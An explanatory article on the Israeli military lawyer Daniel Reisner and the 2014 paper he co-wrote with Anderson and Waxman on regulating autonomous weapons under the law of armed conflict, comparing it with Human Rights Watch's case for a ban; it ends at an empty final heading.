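# Daniel Reisner on adapting the law of armed conflict to autonomous weapons

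## Who was Daniel Reisner, and how did he come to write about autonomous weapons?

Daniel Reisner (d. 2026) was an Israeli lawyer who headed the international law department of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) from 1995 to 2004. In 2014 he and two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia, wrote *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article about weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. They concluded that the existing law of armed conflict, the rules on how war may be fought, offers a good enough framework for such weapons if states adapt it gradually. They argued against both a ban and a moratorium.

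### A military lawyer's career

Reisner took his law degree at Tel Aviv University in 1985, according to Herzog's *Daniel Reisner*, the profile on his law firm's website. He served for 19 years as a legal adviser in the Military Advocate General's Corps, the IDF's legal branch, according to the author's note to his *International Law and Military Operations in Practice*. He retired in 2004, so he must have joined in about 1985. IJL's *Adv. Daniel Reisner*, a biography from the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, gives his final rank as colonel. For almost a decade before he retired, he was the senior lawyer advising Israel's leaders on international law, including counter-terrorism operations.

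Much of Reisner's work was negotiating and drafting. Rubinstein, who headed Israel's delegation to the peace talks with Jordan, recalls in his tribute *On the Passing of a Star* that Reisner came as a young major to help with military matters and was soon working on water and the border as well. Reisner went on to negotiate and draft the 1994 peace treaty with Jordan and the 1995 Interim Agreement with the Palestinians, and he served on Israeli negotiating teams until the American-sponsored talks of 2014 ended. He therefore had professional experience of how states come to agree on rules, a subject the paper discusses.

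He also advised on the use of force. Rubinstein, who later became attorney general, remembers discussing with him IDF operations in Lebanon and the problem of sparing civilians when the enemy fights from among them. In 2000 Reisner's department took part in changing how the IDF treated Palestinian violence. The IDF had handled it as law enforcement, but began to treat it as an armed conflict when the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began that year, broke out in full. According to the Jerusalem Post's interview with Reisner, *Meet the godfather of Israeli experts on international law and war crimes*, the change allowed the IDF to respond far more aggressively, led to more Palestinians being hurt or killed, and made the army more vulnerable to war-crimes prosecutions abroad. Reisner thought in retrospect that the decision was right.

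After leaving the army he opened his own practice, which merged in 2008 into Herzog Fox & Neeman, a large Israeli firm. There he was the partner for public international law, defence and homeland security, and he represented private clients before Israel's Ministry of Defense. WorldECR's *Daniel Reisner*, a profile written about ten years into his time at the firm, names Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Google and Microsoft among his clients. It is unclear whether any of them was a client in 2014, and the author's note in the 2014 paper gives his field of practice but no client names. Readers weighing the paper's proposal that arms developers have a part in shaping the rules should probably know who was paying one of its authors, although this doesn't make the paper's arguments better or worse.

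Reisner died by mid-July 2026, since the American Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists (2026) dated its letter of mourning 15 July. Rubinstein, writing after the funeral, mentions a difficult final period. Neither source gives the day of his death.

### From a talk in Jerusalem to a paper in Newport

Reisner spoke about autonomous weapons nearly three years before the paper came out, at a conference at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem on 29 November 2011. His talk was part of a session on "New Law for New Machines". The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, co-hosted the event. Its programme, *Das humanitäre Völkerrecht und die Herausforderungen durch neue militärische Technologien* (2011), lists his talk as "Humanity for Robots?", with a subtitle about autonomous weapon systems and the principles of the law of armed conflict. The foundation's conference report,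 *Applying International Humanitarian Law in a New Technological Age*, contains only one sentence about the talk and does not include his conclusions. According to the report, he addressed the consequences of bringing automated decision-making machines onto the battlefield and the accountability problems that come with them.

This was early in the debate over autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense published its directive on autonomy in weapons only in November 2012, the same month that Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Anderson and Waxman responded in April 2013 with *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford. They argued that a ban would fail and that the laws of war could regulate these weapons. Reisner had no part in the essay, but the first footnote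 of the 2014 paper describes the paper as an expansion of it.

An expert forum in February 2014 at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, prompted the expansion. In *Readings*, a short post announcing the paper, Anderson and Waxman (2014) name the sponsors as the college's international law department, the law school of Roger Williams University and a rule-of-law centre at West Point, the US Army's academy. They describe the forum as a round table of experts with varied backgrounds and views. They also call Reisner "our good friend", which is almost the only explanation available for how he became the third author. The forum's papers appeared in the college's journal, *International Law Studies*, with this one in volume 90. The three were still working on it after the forum, because it discusses a May 2014 meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the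 UN treaty under which states have debated autonomous weapons ever since.

No other public statement by Reisner on autonomous weapons or military AI has come to light. In January 2015 he recorded a podcast with Waxman for the website Lawfare. *Daniel Reisner on Law, Security, and Peace in the Middle East* (Poplin, 2015) describes a conversation that ranged from the law of targeted killing to the role of morality in legal advice on operations, and does not mention autonomous weapons. Herzog's profile lists a later event called "Defense Tech in Times of War", which may have touched on them. The only known source for his views on the subject is therefore a joint paper, which does not identify who wrote which part.

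### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The paper takes its definition of an autonomous weapon system from the 2012 American directive. Such a system, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by a human operator.

The word "select" is ambiguous. A landmine goes off when somebody steps on it, with no human involved at that moment, so if being triggered counts as selecting, armies have had autonomous weapons for a very long time. Anderson and colleagues exclude mines and consider only sophisticated systems designed to choose among possible targets.

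Many designs stop short of full autonomy. A robot might look for the signature of an enemy weapon and alert a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A more automated version starts the attack itself, and the soldier can only veto it. Another might fire by itself and ask for approval only when it expects civilian damage above a set level. A weapon that performs most steps itself but leaves a human to approve, supervise or override it is highly automated rather than autonomous. The authors think the line between the two is very thin, which is one of their reasons for opposing a ban.

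The 2014 paper's examples of existing systems are the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. All three shoot down incoming missiles or rockets, which can arrive too fast for a person to work through each decision. Human operators switch the system on, watch it and can override it. The 2013 essay had listed the same three as autonomous weapon systems, but the 2014 paper calls such systems highly automated and adds that some people would call them autonomous. The earlier label looks right under the wording of the definition, because the operator can stop the weapon but the weapon does not have to wait for the operator. The two texts have two authors in common and still describe Iron Dome differently, which suggests that a treaty built around the word "autonomous" would be hard to draft.

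These systems do not assess whether someone is a civilian or estimate civilian harm as part of their own targeting decisions. The authors wrote that weapons able to do either did not exist in 2014, and that research towards them was still theoretical.

### The rules a weapon has to meet

A military lawyer asks whether a weapon is lawful at all and, separately, whether a particular use of it is lawful. States answer the first question through a weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Weapons can fail these reviews. Anderson and Waxman note that American defence lawyers rejected blinding laser weapons in the 1990s.

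Three rules of targeting govern the second question. The first, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. This is much harder on a city street, where fighters and residents are mixed together, than over the open ocean, where two aircraft fighting each other have hardly any civilians to mistake for the enemy.

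Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Nobody has a formula for this comparison. The paper calls it "apples and oranges" and observes that some military lawyers simply reason from one past case to the next. Speaking for himself, Reisner was blunter, telling The Jerusalem Post that the law of proportionality was far too vague to be useful and left experts on different sides talking past each other. If he was right, the rule is already a problem for human commanders, even before anyone tries to write it into software.

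The duty of precautions in attack requires whoever plans or carries out an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Commanders meet much of this duty during planning, for instance when they choose a weapon, and their decisions are legally judged on the information they had at the time.

How far these rules bind a state depends on whether they come from treaty or custom. A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary international law is unwritten and binds states generally. Custom arises from the general practice of states, together with their belief that the law requires or permits that practice. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined Additional Protocol I, so its articles bind them only where they also express custom. The authors accept that the articles on proportionality do. They are more guarded about weapons reviews. Scholars widely regard reviewing new weapons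 as a customary duty, but they have reached no such consensus about new methods of warfare, meaning tactics and procedures. The authors say that American and Israeli forces take precautions strictly, but that neither state has publicly formalised a position on whether custom requires them.

### What changed between 2013 and 2014

The core argument stayed the same. Both texts argue that automation enters weapons in small steps, that a ban would be unworkable, and that a weapon should be judged by how well it complies with the law, not by whether a person or a machine fires it. Some passages, including the one on proportionality, reappear almost word for word.

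The paper expands the essay's legal analysis. The essay tested autonomous weapons against two rules on whether a weapon is lawful in itself, and the paper adds a third, which prohibits weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control. The paper also discusses precautions in attack for several pages, where the essay had mentioned them in a parenthesis, and says that when civilians are present, this may in the long run be the hardest targeting rule for an autonomous weapon to satisfy. It covers machine learning in more detail too, and says that people may be unable to predict or even reconstruct what a machine-learning system decides.

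There is no evidence that Reisner was responsible for the pages on precautions. He had spent years advising commanders, but Waxman had held a senior post at the Pentagon, and any of the experts at Newport may have prompted the addition. If anything, the cuts are evidence against Reisner's influence. The essay had answered four objections to autonomous weapons at length, including the objection that nobody could be held accountable when a machine commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The paper shortens all of this. It gives less room to accountability, the one problem Reisner is known to have raised in 2011, than the essay did, though he signed the paper and had nothing to do with the essay.

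One change openly reflects the authors' backgrounds. The essay had said that the United States "very likely accepts" the relevant provisions of Protocol I as custom. The paper's footnote on Article 36 says instead that neither the United States nor Israel appears to have expressed an official view on the customary status of each aspect of that article, and attributes this caution to the fact that the authors include former national security officials of both countries.

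The advice also changed. The essay was addressed mainly to the US government. It recommended that Washington work out its own principles, resist its habit of secrecy and promote its standards in talks with other countries, as a better approach than treaties. The paper addresses states in general and proposes rules at three levels: international, national, and among arms developers and militaries. It describes some form of international instrument, possibly even a new protocol to the CCW, as "probably needed eventually", though this would mostly record what states had already come to agree on in practice.

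## What did the 2014 paper say the law requires, and what rules did it propose?

Anderson and colleagues argue that autonomy by itself never makes a weapon unlawful, and that nearly all the legal difficulty is in deciding where and how to use an autonomous weapon. Much of their analysis follows *Out of the Loop* (2013), an article by Schmitt and Thurnher, two professors at the Naval War College.

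### Can autonomy make a weapon unlawful?

Three rules can make a weapon unlawful however it is used. One bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that they cannot be aimed at a military target when used as designed. Few weapons fail this test. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq fired Scud missiles at cities, which was unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit any particular military target there. But Schmitt and Thurnher think the missile itself was lawful, since Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, they think an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians at all could lawfully be used against tanks in a remote desert, provided its users can keep it inside that area and, arguably, limit how long it operates.

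Because the test looks at intended use, it can also rule out some autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an anti-personnel system designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not distinguish civilians from combatants. The outcome of a review therefore depends largely on the purpose the state declares for the weapon. A system described as a desert weapon could pass, and only the law on use would then prohibit sending it into a town.

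Another rule protects combatants by banning weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The usual example is a shell filled with glass shards that do not show up on an X-ray. The rule concerns the wound, so it applies equally whether a person or a machine fired the shell.

The ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects looks like a greater threat to autonomous weapons. The standard example is a biological weapon, because nobody can control where a virus spreads after its release. A critic could say that a weapon running on probabilistic software is uncontrollable too, since nobody can predict every decision it will make. Anderson and colleagues answer in a footnote that the rule is about effects nobody can control, and that an unpredictable weapon may have ordinary effects. For instance, a drone might choose its targets in an unexpected order but still fire a missile with a known blast.

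That answer may be too quick, because the treaty provision, which Schmitt and Thurnher quote, covers weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires, and the Protocol requires armies to attack only military targets. If nobody can predict what a weapon will hit, it is hard to see how anyone can limit its effects in that way, however small each explosion is. Reisner and his co-authors could reply that operators can limit the area, time and type of target, and that a weapon which strays outside those limits is probably indiscriminate by nature anyway. This seems a good reply, but it makes the weapon's lawfulness depend on whether the limits work. Their conclusion includes that condition, since they say that an autonomous weapon passes this test if it has sufficiently reliable parameters and can strike specific targets on the same legal terms as a human soldier.

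### Over the ocean and in the city

Once a weapon has passed these tests, the setting matters most. The authors' clearest contrast is between air combat over the open ocean and fighting in a city. They expect that military aircraft may one day fly so fast and turn so hard that only an autonomous system could fly them. The weapons on board might then need to be automated too, to keep up. With so few civilians over the open ocean, even a crude ability to tell targets apart might be enough.

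The sea is not always empty of civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for an attacker. Schmitt and Thurnher rightly cite the incident in reply to critics of automation, because the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing while the crew believed it was descending to attack. But a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon at sea evidently still needs to know where airliners fly.

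Better sensors would solve only part of the problem of distinction in a city. Schmitt and Thurnher list what modern sensors can detect about an object, including its shape, size, speed, material and electronic emissions. These are good ways to recognise a tank, but shape and size don't distinguish a fighter in civilian clothes from the civilians around him.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, studies systems that propose targets for a human to approve. These are not autonomous weapons, but they must also distinguish fighters from civilians. Where fighters wear no uniform, such a system can combine many weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address, into a probability that someone is a fighter. Somebody then has to decide how high that probability must be for the system to propose the person as a target. In Wolf's invented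 example, 99 per cent of those who show every sign are real targets, but half of all real targets do not show every sign. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also puts more civilians on the list.

The contrast also holds for proportionality. Over the ocean there are usually no civilians, so a commander has no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. In a city almost any strike requires that comparison, and Anderson and colleagues call it an open question whether anyone will ever build a machine that can make it.

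### Why proportionality is hard to program

Estimating civilian deaths, which is half of the comparison, is already partly automated. American forces follow a set procedure, aided by software, that bases the estimate on factors such as the weapon's precision, its blast and the construction of nearby buildings. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why an autonomous weapon could not do the same. But somebody must still compare the estimate with the military advantage, which changes as the war goes on. Their example is a command post whose destruction would probably kill five civilians. Destroying it brings less advantage when the enemy is close to defeat than it does early in the war, so the five deaths could be excessive by then even if they would have been acceptable earlier.

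They suggest that people could set the numbers beforehand. A weapon might be programmed to allow at most one civilian death for each tank it destroys, a limit they think would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Later versions might raise the limit automatically if the tank belonged to a large group or was heading for the front. This could work, but somebody has to choose the numbers, and well-informed people disagree widely about them.

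Reisner took part in an exercise that showed this. In 2002 Major General Amos Yadlin led an Israeli team that examined how the laws of war apply to targeted killing, with Reisner and the philosopher Asa Kasher among its members. Feldman and Blau (2009), in the Haaretz newspaper article *Consent and advise*, report that the members had to imagine a Palestinian bachelor aged between 18 and 45 who was certain to kill an Israeli man of similar age the next day. They had one chance to kill him first, with a missile that was certain to work, and had to say how many other Palestinian bachelors of that age they would accept killing with the same missile.

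The team members wrote down their answers, which ranged from zero to "as many as needed" and averaged 3.14. The average must have left out "as many as needed" or assigned it a number, since an unlimited number can't be averaged. Reisner's answer was two. A machine using his answer as its limit would call off a strike expected to kill three bystanders, but one using the team's average would fire.

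Reisner also told Feldman and Blau that he might answer differently if asked whether to sacrifice an Israeli man for three Palestinians, although that is the same choice described from the other side. He had noticed that younger people and people with families tended to give higher numbers, and that answers varied with political outlook. If so, a weapon programmed from officers' answers would behave differently depending on which officers the programmer asked.

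The question also assumed certainty, but real cases always involve uncertainty. If the intelligence is only 50 per cent likely to be right and the missile 80 per cent likely to hit, the strike saves 0.4 of a life on average. Should Reisner's limit of two then fall to 0.8? A computer can easily do the multiplication, but no legal rule settles whether it is the right calculation.

Yadlin and Kasher had asked a mathematician for a formula for the acceptable number of civilian deaths per terrorist killed, according to The New York Sun's *Israel Faces ‘Tragic Dilemma’ Over Targeted Killing*. Twelve years later there was still no such formula, and Anderson and colleagues thought people could agree only about truly gross cases.

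One small team's answer to a moral question is weak evidence about the law, but a much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested experimentally how reliably people apply proportionality. Their sample included 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 military officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Three of the researchers, De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, later discussed the philosophical implications in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They summarise the result by saying that experts failed to converge reasonably on how many civilians an attack on a legitimate target may kill.

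None of this proves that a machine would do worse than a person. Anderson and colleagues point out that many military lawyers doubt whether human soldiers can really apply the test either, and that a machine with a fixed limit would at least be consistent. But engineers need right answers to test software against. Distinction has right answers, since a person either was or was not a fighter, even if that is hard to find out, while proportionality has them only in extreme cases. Anderson and colleagues still see no reason in principle why an autonomous system could not satisfy the law of targeting. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with Reisner's complaint to The Jerusalem Post that proportionality is too vague to be useful.

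### What is left to the commander

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means on people. Anderson and colleagues expect much of the legal analysis to happen before anyone switches the weapon on. The commander has to judge whether civilians are likely to be present, how much military value the attack has, and what the weapon can and cannot do in those conditions. The commander also has to choose the weapon's settings. They argue that getting these decisions right should leave the machine less room for error.

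Reisner held a similar view of his own work as a legal adviser. He told Feldman and Blau about an operation that might harm civilians and needed a decision within 15 minutes. A senior officer asked him whether he had authorised it yet. Reisner told the officers that the decision and the responsibility were theirs, though he also told them which way he leaned. He did not claim to know the right answer to the question from 2002. He thought a commander had to ask it before an attack, and that the lawyer had done his job once the commander had answered it reasonably. Schmitt and Thurnher had already written in 2013 that the people who program and launch an autonomous weapon remain fully responsible for the proportionality decision, so the 2014 paper's pages on commanders need not have come from him.

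This arrangement should work well over the ocean. A commander can check the civil air routes and confine the weapon to a certain area for a certain time, and little is likely to change before it fires. In a city, the commander's information can be out of date within minutes because a family comes home or a school lets out. The authors accept that a fully autonomous weapon would probably have to be able to break off or alter an attack, sometimes even during the launch. They suggest that this may make precautions the hardest rule of all. Planners cannot foresee everything that will happen around civilians, so a fully autonomous weapon would have to deal with whatever they missed.

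In 2014 they thought that a machine cut off from the wider planning of an attack was "a long way away, if not entirely fanciful". They also compared the machine with a soldier who sees only a small part of a battle. The law does not blame that soldier for precautions that others planned reasonably. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a soldier who sees a child walk into the line of fire can stop. If a weapon cannot detect the child, the commander has to rule out sending it into that street.

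### Weapons that nobody fully understands

All of this assumes that commanders know what their weapons will do. Anderson and colleagues call the opacity of machine-learning systems perhaps the main difficulty, but they do not think it fundamentally changes the problem. They say that operators of existing automated equipment often have little idea how it works inside, yet armies still use it within the rules because the operators generally understand its capabilities and limits.

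This argument conflates not knowing how a system works with not knowing how it will behave. A sailor may know nothing about a radar's electronics and still know, from years of tests and use, at what range it will detect an aircraft. Testing may not make a system that has learned from data as predictable, since it can behave well in every situation its testers tried and badly in one they did not think of. The authors themselves include systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict in their description of the difficulty. Their comparison with existing equipment shows that armies can manage without understanding the mechanism, which is the easier half of the problem.

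They would have a better defence if somebody could measure how often a system goes wrong. Wolf's first proposed precaution for systems that propose targets is to find out how often they mark civilians. The testers do not need to know why the errors happen. Once the rate is known, a state can decide whether the system and its human checkers together meet the legal minimum, and whether an improvement justifies the military disadvantage it would bring. Wolf compares a system that is wrong about two in every ten people it marks with one that is wrong about one in a hundred. If each marks 1,000 people, halving the errors takes 100 civilians off the first list and five off the second. A state might be obliged to accept a delay that spares 100 civilians, even if the same delay would be hard to justify for five.

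Wolf expects less from the operator at the end of the process, who is unlikely to have the time or ability to retrace how a complex system reached its result. A more realistic check is whether the result looks right. He cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. According to those reports, whose accuracy is disputed, operators checked only that the proposed target was a man, which would catch very few mistakes. Wolf therefore looks for precautions at earlier stages, such as choosing which signs count and what score is sufficient. This supports the view of Anderson and colleagues that people can do much of the legal work in advance. It also moves much of that work from the commander to whoever builds and tests the system.

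An error rate measured in one city may not hold in another, or in the same city after the enemy has worked out which habits attract attention. Testers also have to know who really was a fighter, which is hard to establish in a city. The 2014 paper quotes a report from the International Committee of the Red Cross that found no standard methods for testing and evaluating autonomous systems, and it says military lawyers should help turn legal requirements into tests that engineers can run.

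### Rules at three levels

The authors describe their proposal as mainly procedural. At a minimum, the international instrument would confirm that the existing law of armed conflict governs autonomous weapons, that these weapons are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them before use. It could also set out what information commanders need, and what questions they must ask, before they deploy such a weapon.

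The instrument might also set rules for designers. The authors mention a human override or "kill switch", a mechanism for the weapon to neutralise itself, and a minimum standard for the sensors of any weapon that may have to tell civilians from combatants. They raise all of these as questions without committing to any. This is a pity, because the sensor standard would directly address the weakness in their argument about cities, and readers would like to know whether they thought it necessary.

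The authors lean towards setting out the rules in an expert manual. Their model is the Tallinn Manual of 2013, in which legal experts commissioned by a NATO cyber defence centre set out how international law applies to cyber warfare. They want states to take a more direct part in theirs and to endorse it. A manual does not bind anyone, but its drafters can find out where governments agree without asking them to sign anything.

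Each country would write its own national rules on the same subjects. The authors accept that many details would stay secret, but they urge states to publish their general policies and share good practice, as the United States had begun to do with its 2012 directive.

The remaining level is arms developers and armed forces. Developers need to know which systems they should not build, and armed forces need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Anderson and colleagues want the lawyers who review weapons to work with both groups throughout design, development and testing. They also want developers and armed forces to join the discussions at the higher levels, because often only these groups will understand the practical problems. They think work at all three levels should proceed together.

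The authors would have states wait until their practices converge before negotiating a treaty. They believe states will comply with a treaty only if it largely records standards they have already come to share while developing real systems. They prefer informal discussions in which states share information openly, because formal talks that start too early tend to lock governments into rigid positions.

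This is hard to reconcile with their point that international lawyers rarely get to consider a problem before it becomes a real dilemma, and that autonomous weapons offered a brief chance to settle the rules before armies fielded them in large numbers. If shared standards emerge only as states build the weapons, that chance may be gone before there are any standards to write down. National policies and engineering standards could provide some rules in the meantime, but other governments can converge only on practice they can see, and the authors expect much of it to remain secret.

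## Why did the authors oppose a ban, and how has that position fared?

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman thought that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail, and that it would lead to civilian deaths if it succeeded. Since then, most states in the CCW talks have come to favour binding rules of some kind. They still have no treaty because several of the biggest arms producers oppose one.

### What the critics had proposed

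Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked every state to stop testing, making, acquiring and using such weapons until states had agreed on a legal framework. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, argued that lethal decisions should require "meaningful human control". The phrase became a major theme of the CCW meeting in May 2014.

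Anderson and colleagues spend little time on the moratorium. They say nobody needs to wait for a framework because the law of armed conflict already provides one. This doesn't really answer Heyns, because they also think states have yet to work out how that law applies to autonomous weapons. They differ from him over whether states should keep building the weapons in the meantime.

The fullest reply from supporters of a ban is Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), which lists 16 arguments against a ban and rebuts each. It cites the 2014 paper in five footnotes, but the main text never names it, referring only to "critics". *Making the Case* quotes Anderson and Waxman's 2013 essay much more often.

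### Where would a ban draw the line?

Weapons become autonomous in small steps, from a machine that only alerts a soldier to one that acts alone. Anderson and colleagues argue that no treaty could reliably identify that last step, because the technology is basically the same throughout. A supervisor with too many targets and too little time may also supervise in name only, so a weapon's real autonomy depends partly on staffing and training. Even the term "lethal decision making" is unclear, since it may or may not cover a machine that fires at a tank with a crew inside.

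Human Rights Watch answers that states usually settle definitions last. Negotiators of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty started from a definition in an older protocol and were still arguing about it at their final conference. Human Rights Watch says that by 2016 most states already shared a rough idea of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human control. Israel told the 2016 CCW meeting that there seemed to be no agreement on an exact definition.

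Countries have since managed to agree on a definition. In September 2026, after twelve years, 128 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to New Vision's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was still not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced it. The authors also accept that proportionality binds every army although nobody has a formula for it, so they can hardly reject a ban just because its boundary is vague.

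Their argument about enforcement is better. An engineer who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. A state could therefore show inspectors an approval button in peacetime, then disable it with a software update when war begins, without changing how the weapon looks from outside.

Human Rights Watch argues that a ban would be easier to enforce than regulation, because monitors would know that any use was unlawful and would not have to judge each case. That works for landmines, because a mine is easy to recognise. With an autonomous weapon, monitors would first have to find out whether a human had approved the attack. Human Rights Watch also worries that a repressive government might override limits in a weapon's software. It raises this only as an objection to regulation, but such an override would also defeat a ban that still allowed supervised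 weapons.

The authors' own proposals are no easier to check. A software update could disable a mandatory kill switch too, and weapons reviews are mostly secret. According to Human Rights Watch, fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process in 2016, and none was known to have disclosed a review that rejected a weapon.

### Would the states outside a ban win?

Anderson and colleagues warn that a ban would give a clear advantage to states that refused to join it, or joined and cheated. Human Rights Watch thinks the states that joined would lose less than this suggests, because remotely controlled drones can already be precise and keep soldiers out of danger, and simpler automatic systems can shoot down missiles. It also expects any lead to be short-lived, citing an open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics experts predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs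 of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce.

Even after this reply, autonomous weapons have two advantages. They can react faster than a person, and they can keep fighting after the enemy has cut their radio link. Human Rights Watch treats both as dangers because fast machines could escalate a conflict before anybody stopped them, and nobody can correct a machine that is out of contact. These dangers give every state a reason to want a ban that all the others obey, but not to obey one that its enemy ignores.

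In arguing for a ban, Human Rights Watch points to earlier treaties against poison gas, biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. It notes that opponents had called the landmine and cluster munition treaties impossible. Both were adopted, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined either. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia.

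All four of the absent powers did accept the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before any army had deployed the weapons. It is the closest precedent for a pre-emptive ban, but Anderson and colleagues note that it is narrow, covering only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies probably gave up little by accepting it, but they would give up much more under a ban on autonomous weapons.

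The Jerusalem Post, paraphrasing Reisner in an interview, reports that he was frustrated by how randomly weapons other than biological and chemical ones get banned. The interview includes no examples and does not connect the remark with autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers may show what he meant, since a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy dead but may not use a laser designed to blind him.

Human Rights Watch's account of that ban's origin partly supports him. It says that a shared horror of deliberate blinding helped to bring the ban about, although experts did not agree that the weapons broke the existing rules. But it does not consider this arbitrary, because it relies on the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war which says that people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case. On this view, public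 revulsion is itself a legal reason to ban a weapon.

The conscience of the world is hard to measure. Human Rights Watch cites a 2015 survey in which 67 per cent of respondents wanted an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, but this is weak evidence because the survey had only 1,002 respondents from 54 countries, or about 19 per country.

### Would a ban cost civilian lives?

Machines don't feel the fear, anger or desire for revenge that lead soldiers to kill civilians. They also have no lives to protect, so their operators are under less pressure to shoot first. Anderson and colleagues add that speed can make an attack more accurate, because a civilian has less time to walk into the target area. They cite Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow and could not stay overhead long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city full of civilians.

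NATO's solution in Libya, however, was to ask the United States for armed Predator drones, which human pilots fly remotely. This supports Human Rights Watch's claim that armies can get much of the benefit without giving up human control.

Human Rights Watch also argues that emotions protect civilians, because most people are very reluctant to kill. Its evidence includes S.L.A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops in the Second World War would fire at the enemy. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures, and reluctance to shoot enemy soldiers is only indirect evidence about civilians. A more convincing point is that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, a risk that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not face.

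In their 2014 paper, the authors say that autonomous weapons could be lawful in deserts, at sea or against incoming rockets, even if they would be unlawful in cities. Human Rights Watch cites them for this and replies that people once defended cluster munitions in the same way, as weapons for use against military targets in empty desert. Armies then used cluster munitions in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. The authors could say that those uses were already unlawful or at least open to legal challenge. But their argument depends on armies using autonomous weapons only where they are safe, and this history is a good reason to doubt that they will.

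### Should the law prefer a human to a machine?

Anderson and colleagues want rules that are "scrupulously neutral as between human or machine". They argue that meaningful human control is the wrong goal because what matters is how well the attacker complies with the law. If a machine would kill five civilians where a human crew would kill ten, the law should favour the machine.

Some opponents would reject the machine even then. Heyns argued that a machine has no morality and is not mortal itself, and so should have no power of life and death over people. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so letting it decide to end one treats that life as worth less. If this is right, no improvement in accuracy would make the weapons acceptable. The authors barely engage with this argument. They say only that the principle of humanity is about protecting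 people by whatever means work best. They could have added that artillery and long-range missiles already kill people the attackers never see. The argument from dignity is also hard to accept in a case like the one above, where five more people would die for a principle that may have meant little to them.

Other opponents doubt that autonomous weapons would ever perform better than humans. Human Rights Watch says that telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, can depend on tone of voice, facial expression and body language. In 2016 it thought technology was highly unlikely ever to match human judgement in this. AI has improved so much since then that this prediction looks doubtful, but general progress does not show that any particular weapon can recognise a surrender during a battle.

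Human Rights Watch's point about timing does not depend on such predictions. An attack must be proportionate when it happens, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon must decide earlier, based on a forecast of what the weapon will meet and how it will react. That is why Human Rights Watch wants human control over each attack, while Anderson and colleagues accept that much of the judgement can be made before launch. Human Rights Watch's case is stronger the longer a weapon operates alone and the more civilians are nearby.

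Another problem is whom to punish when an autonomous weapon acts unlawfully. A machine cannot have criminal intent. Human Rights Watch argues that its commander would usually escape punishment too, because he did not order the unlawful act and may have been unable to foresee it. Military law can punish superiors for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, but a malfunction is not a crime. Victims could try to sue, but American law shields manufacturers that follow the government's specifications.

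Anderson and colleagues say that responsibility for an operation belongs to the commander. He can be held responsible if he was reckless, for instance by sending a weapon built for the desert into a town. If he acted reasonably and the weapon killed civilians anyway, probably nobody is guilty. The same is true today when a human soldier makes a reasonable mistake, so part of this gap in responsibility already exists. The scale would be new, because an army could run the same faulty software in a thousand weapons.

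The authors are not entirely neutral. They ask whether every autonomous weapon should have a human override, which would matter only if humans should sometimes have the last word. They could defend an override as a practical safeguard rather than a preference in principle, but supporters of meaningful human control can defend much of their position the same way.

Governments have mostly not taken up the neutrality principle. Human Rights Watch counted at least 26 states, including Israel, that spoke in 2016 of a need for some human control or involvement. The United States used the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves room for weapons that choose targets without human approval.

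### Twelve years of talks

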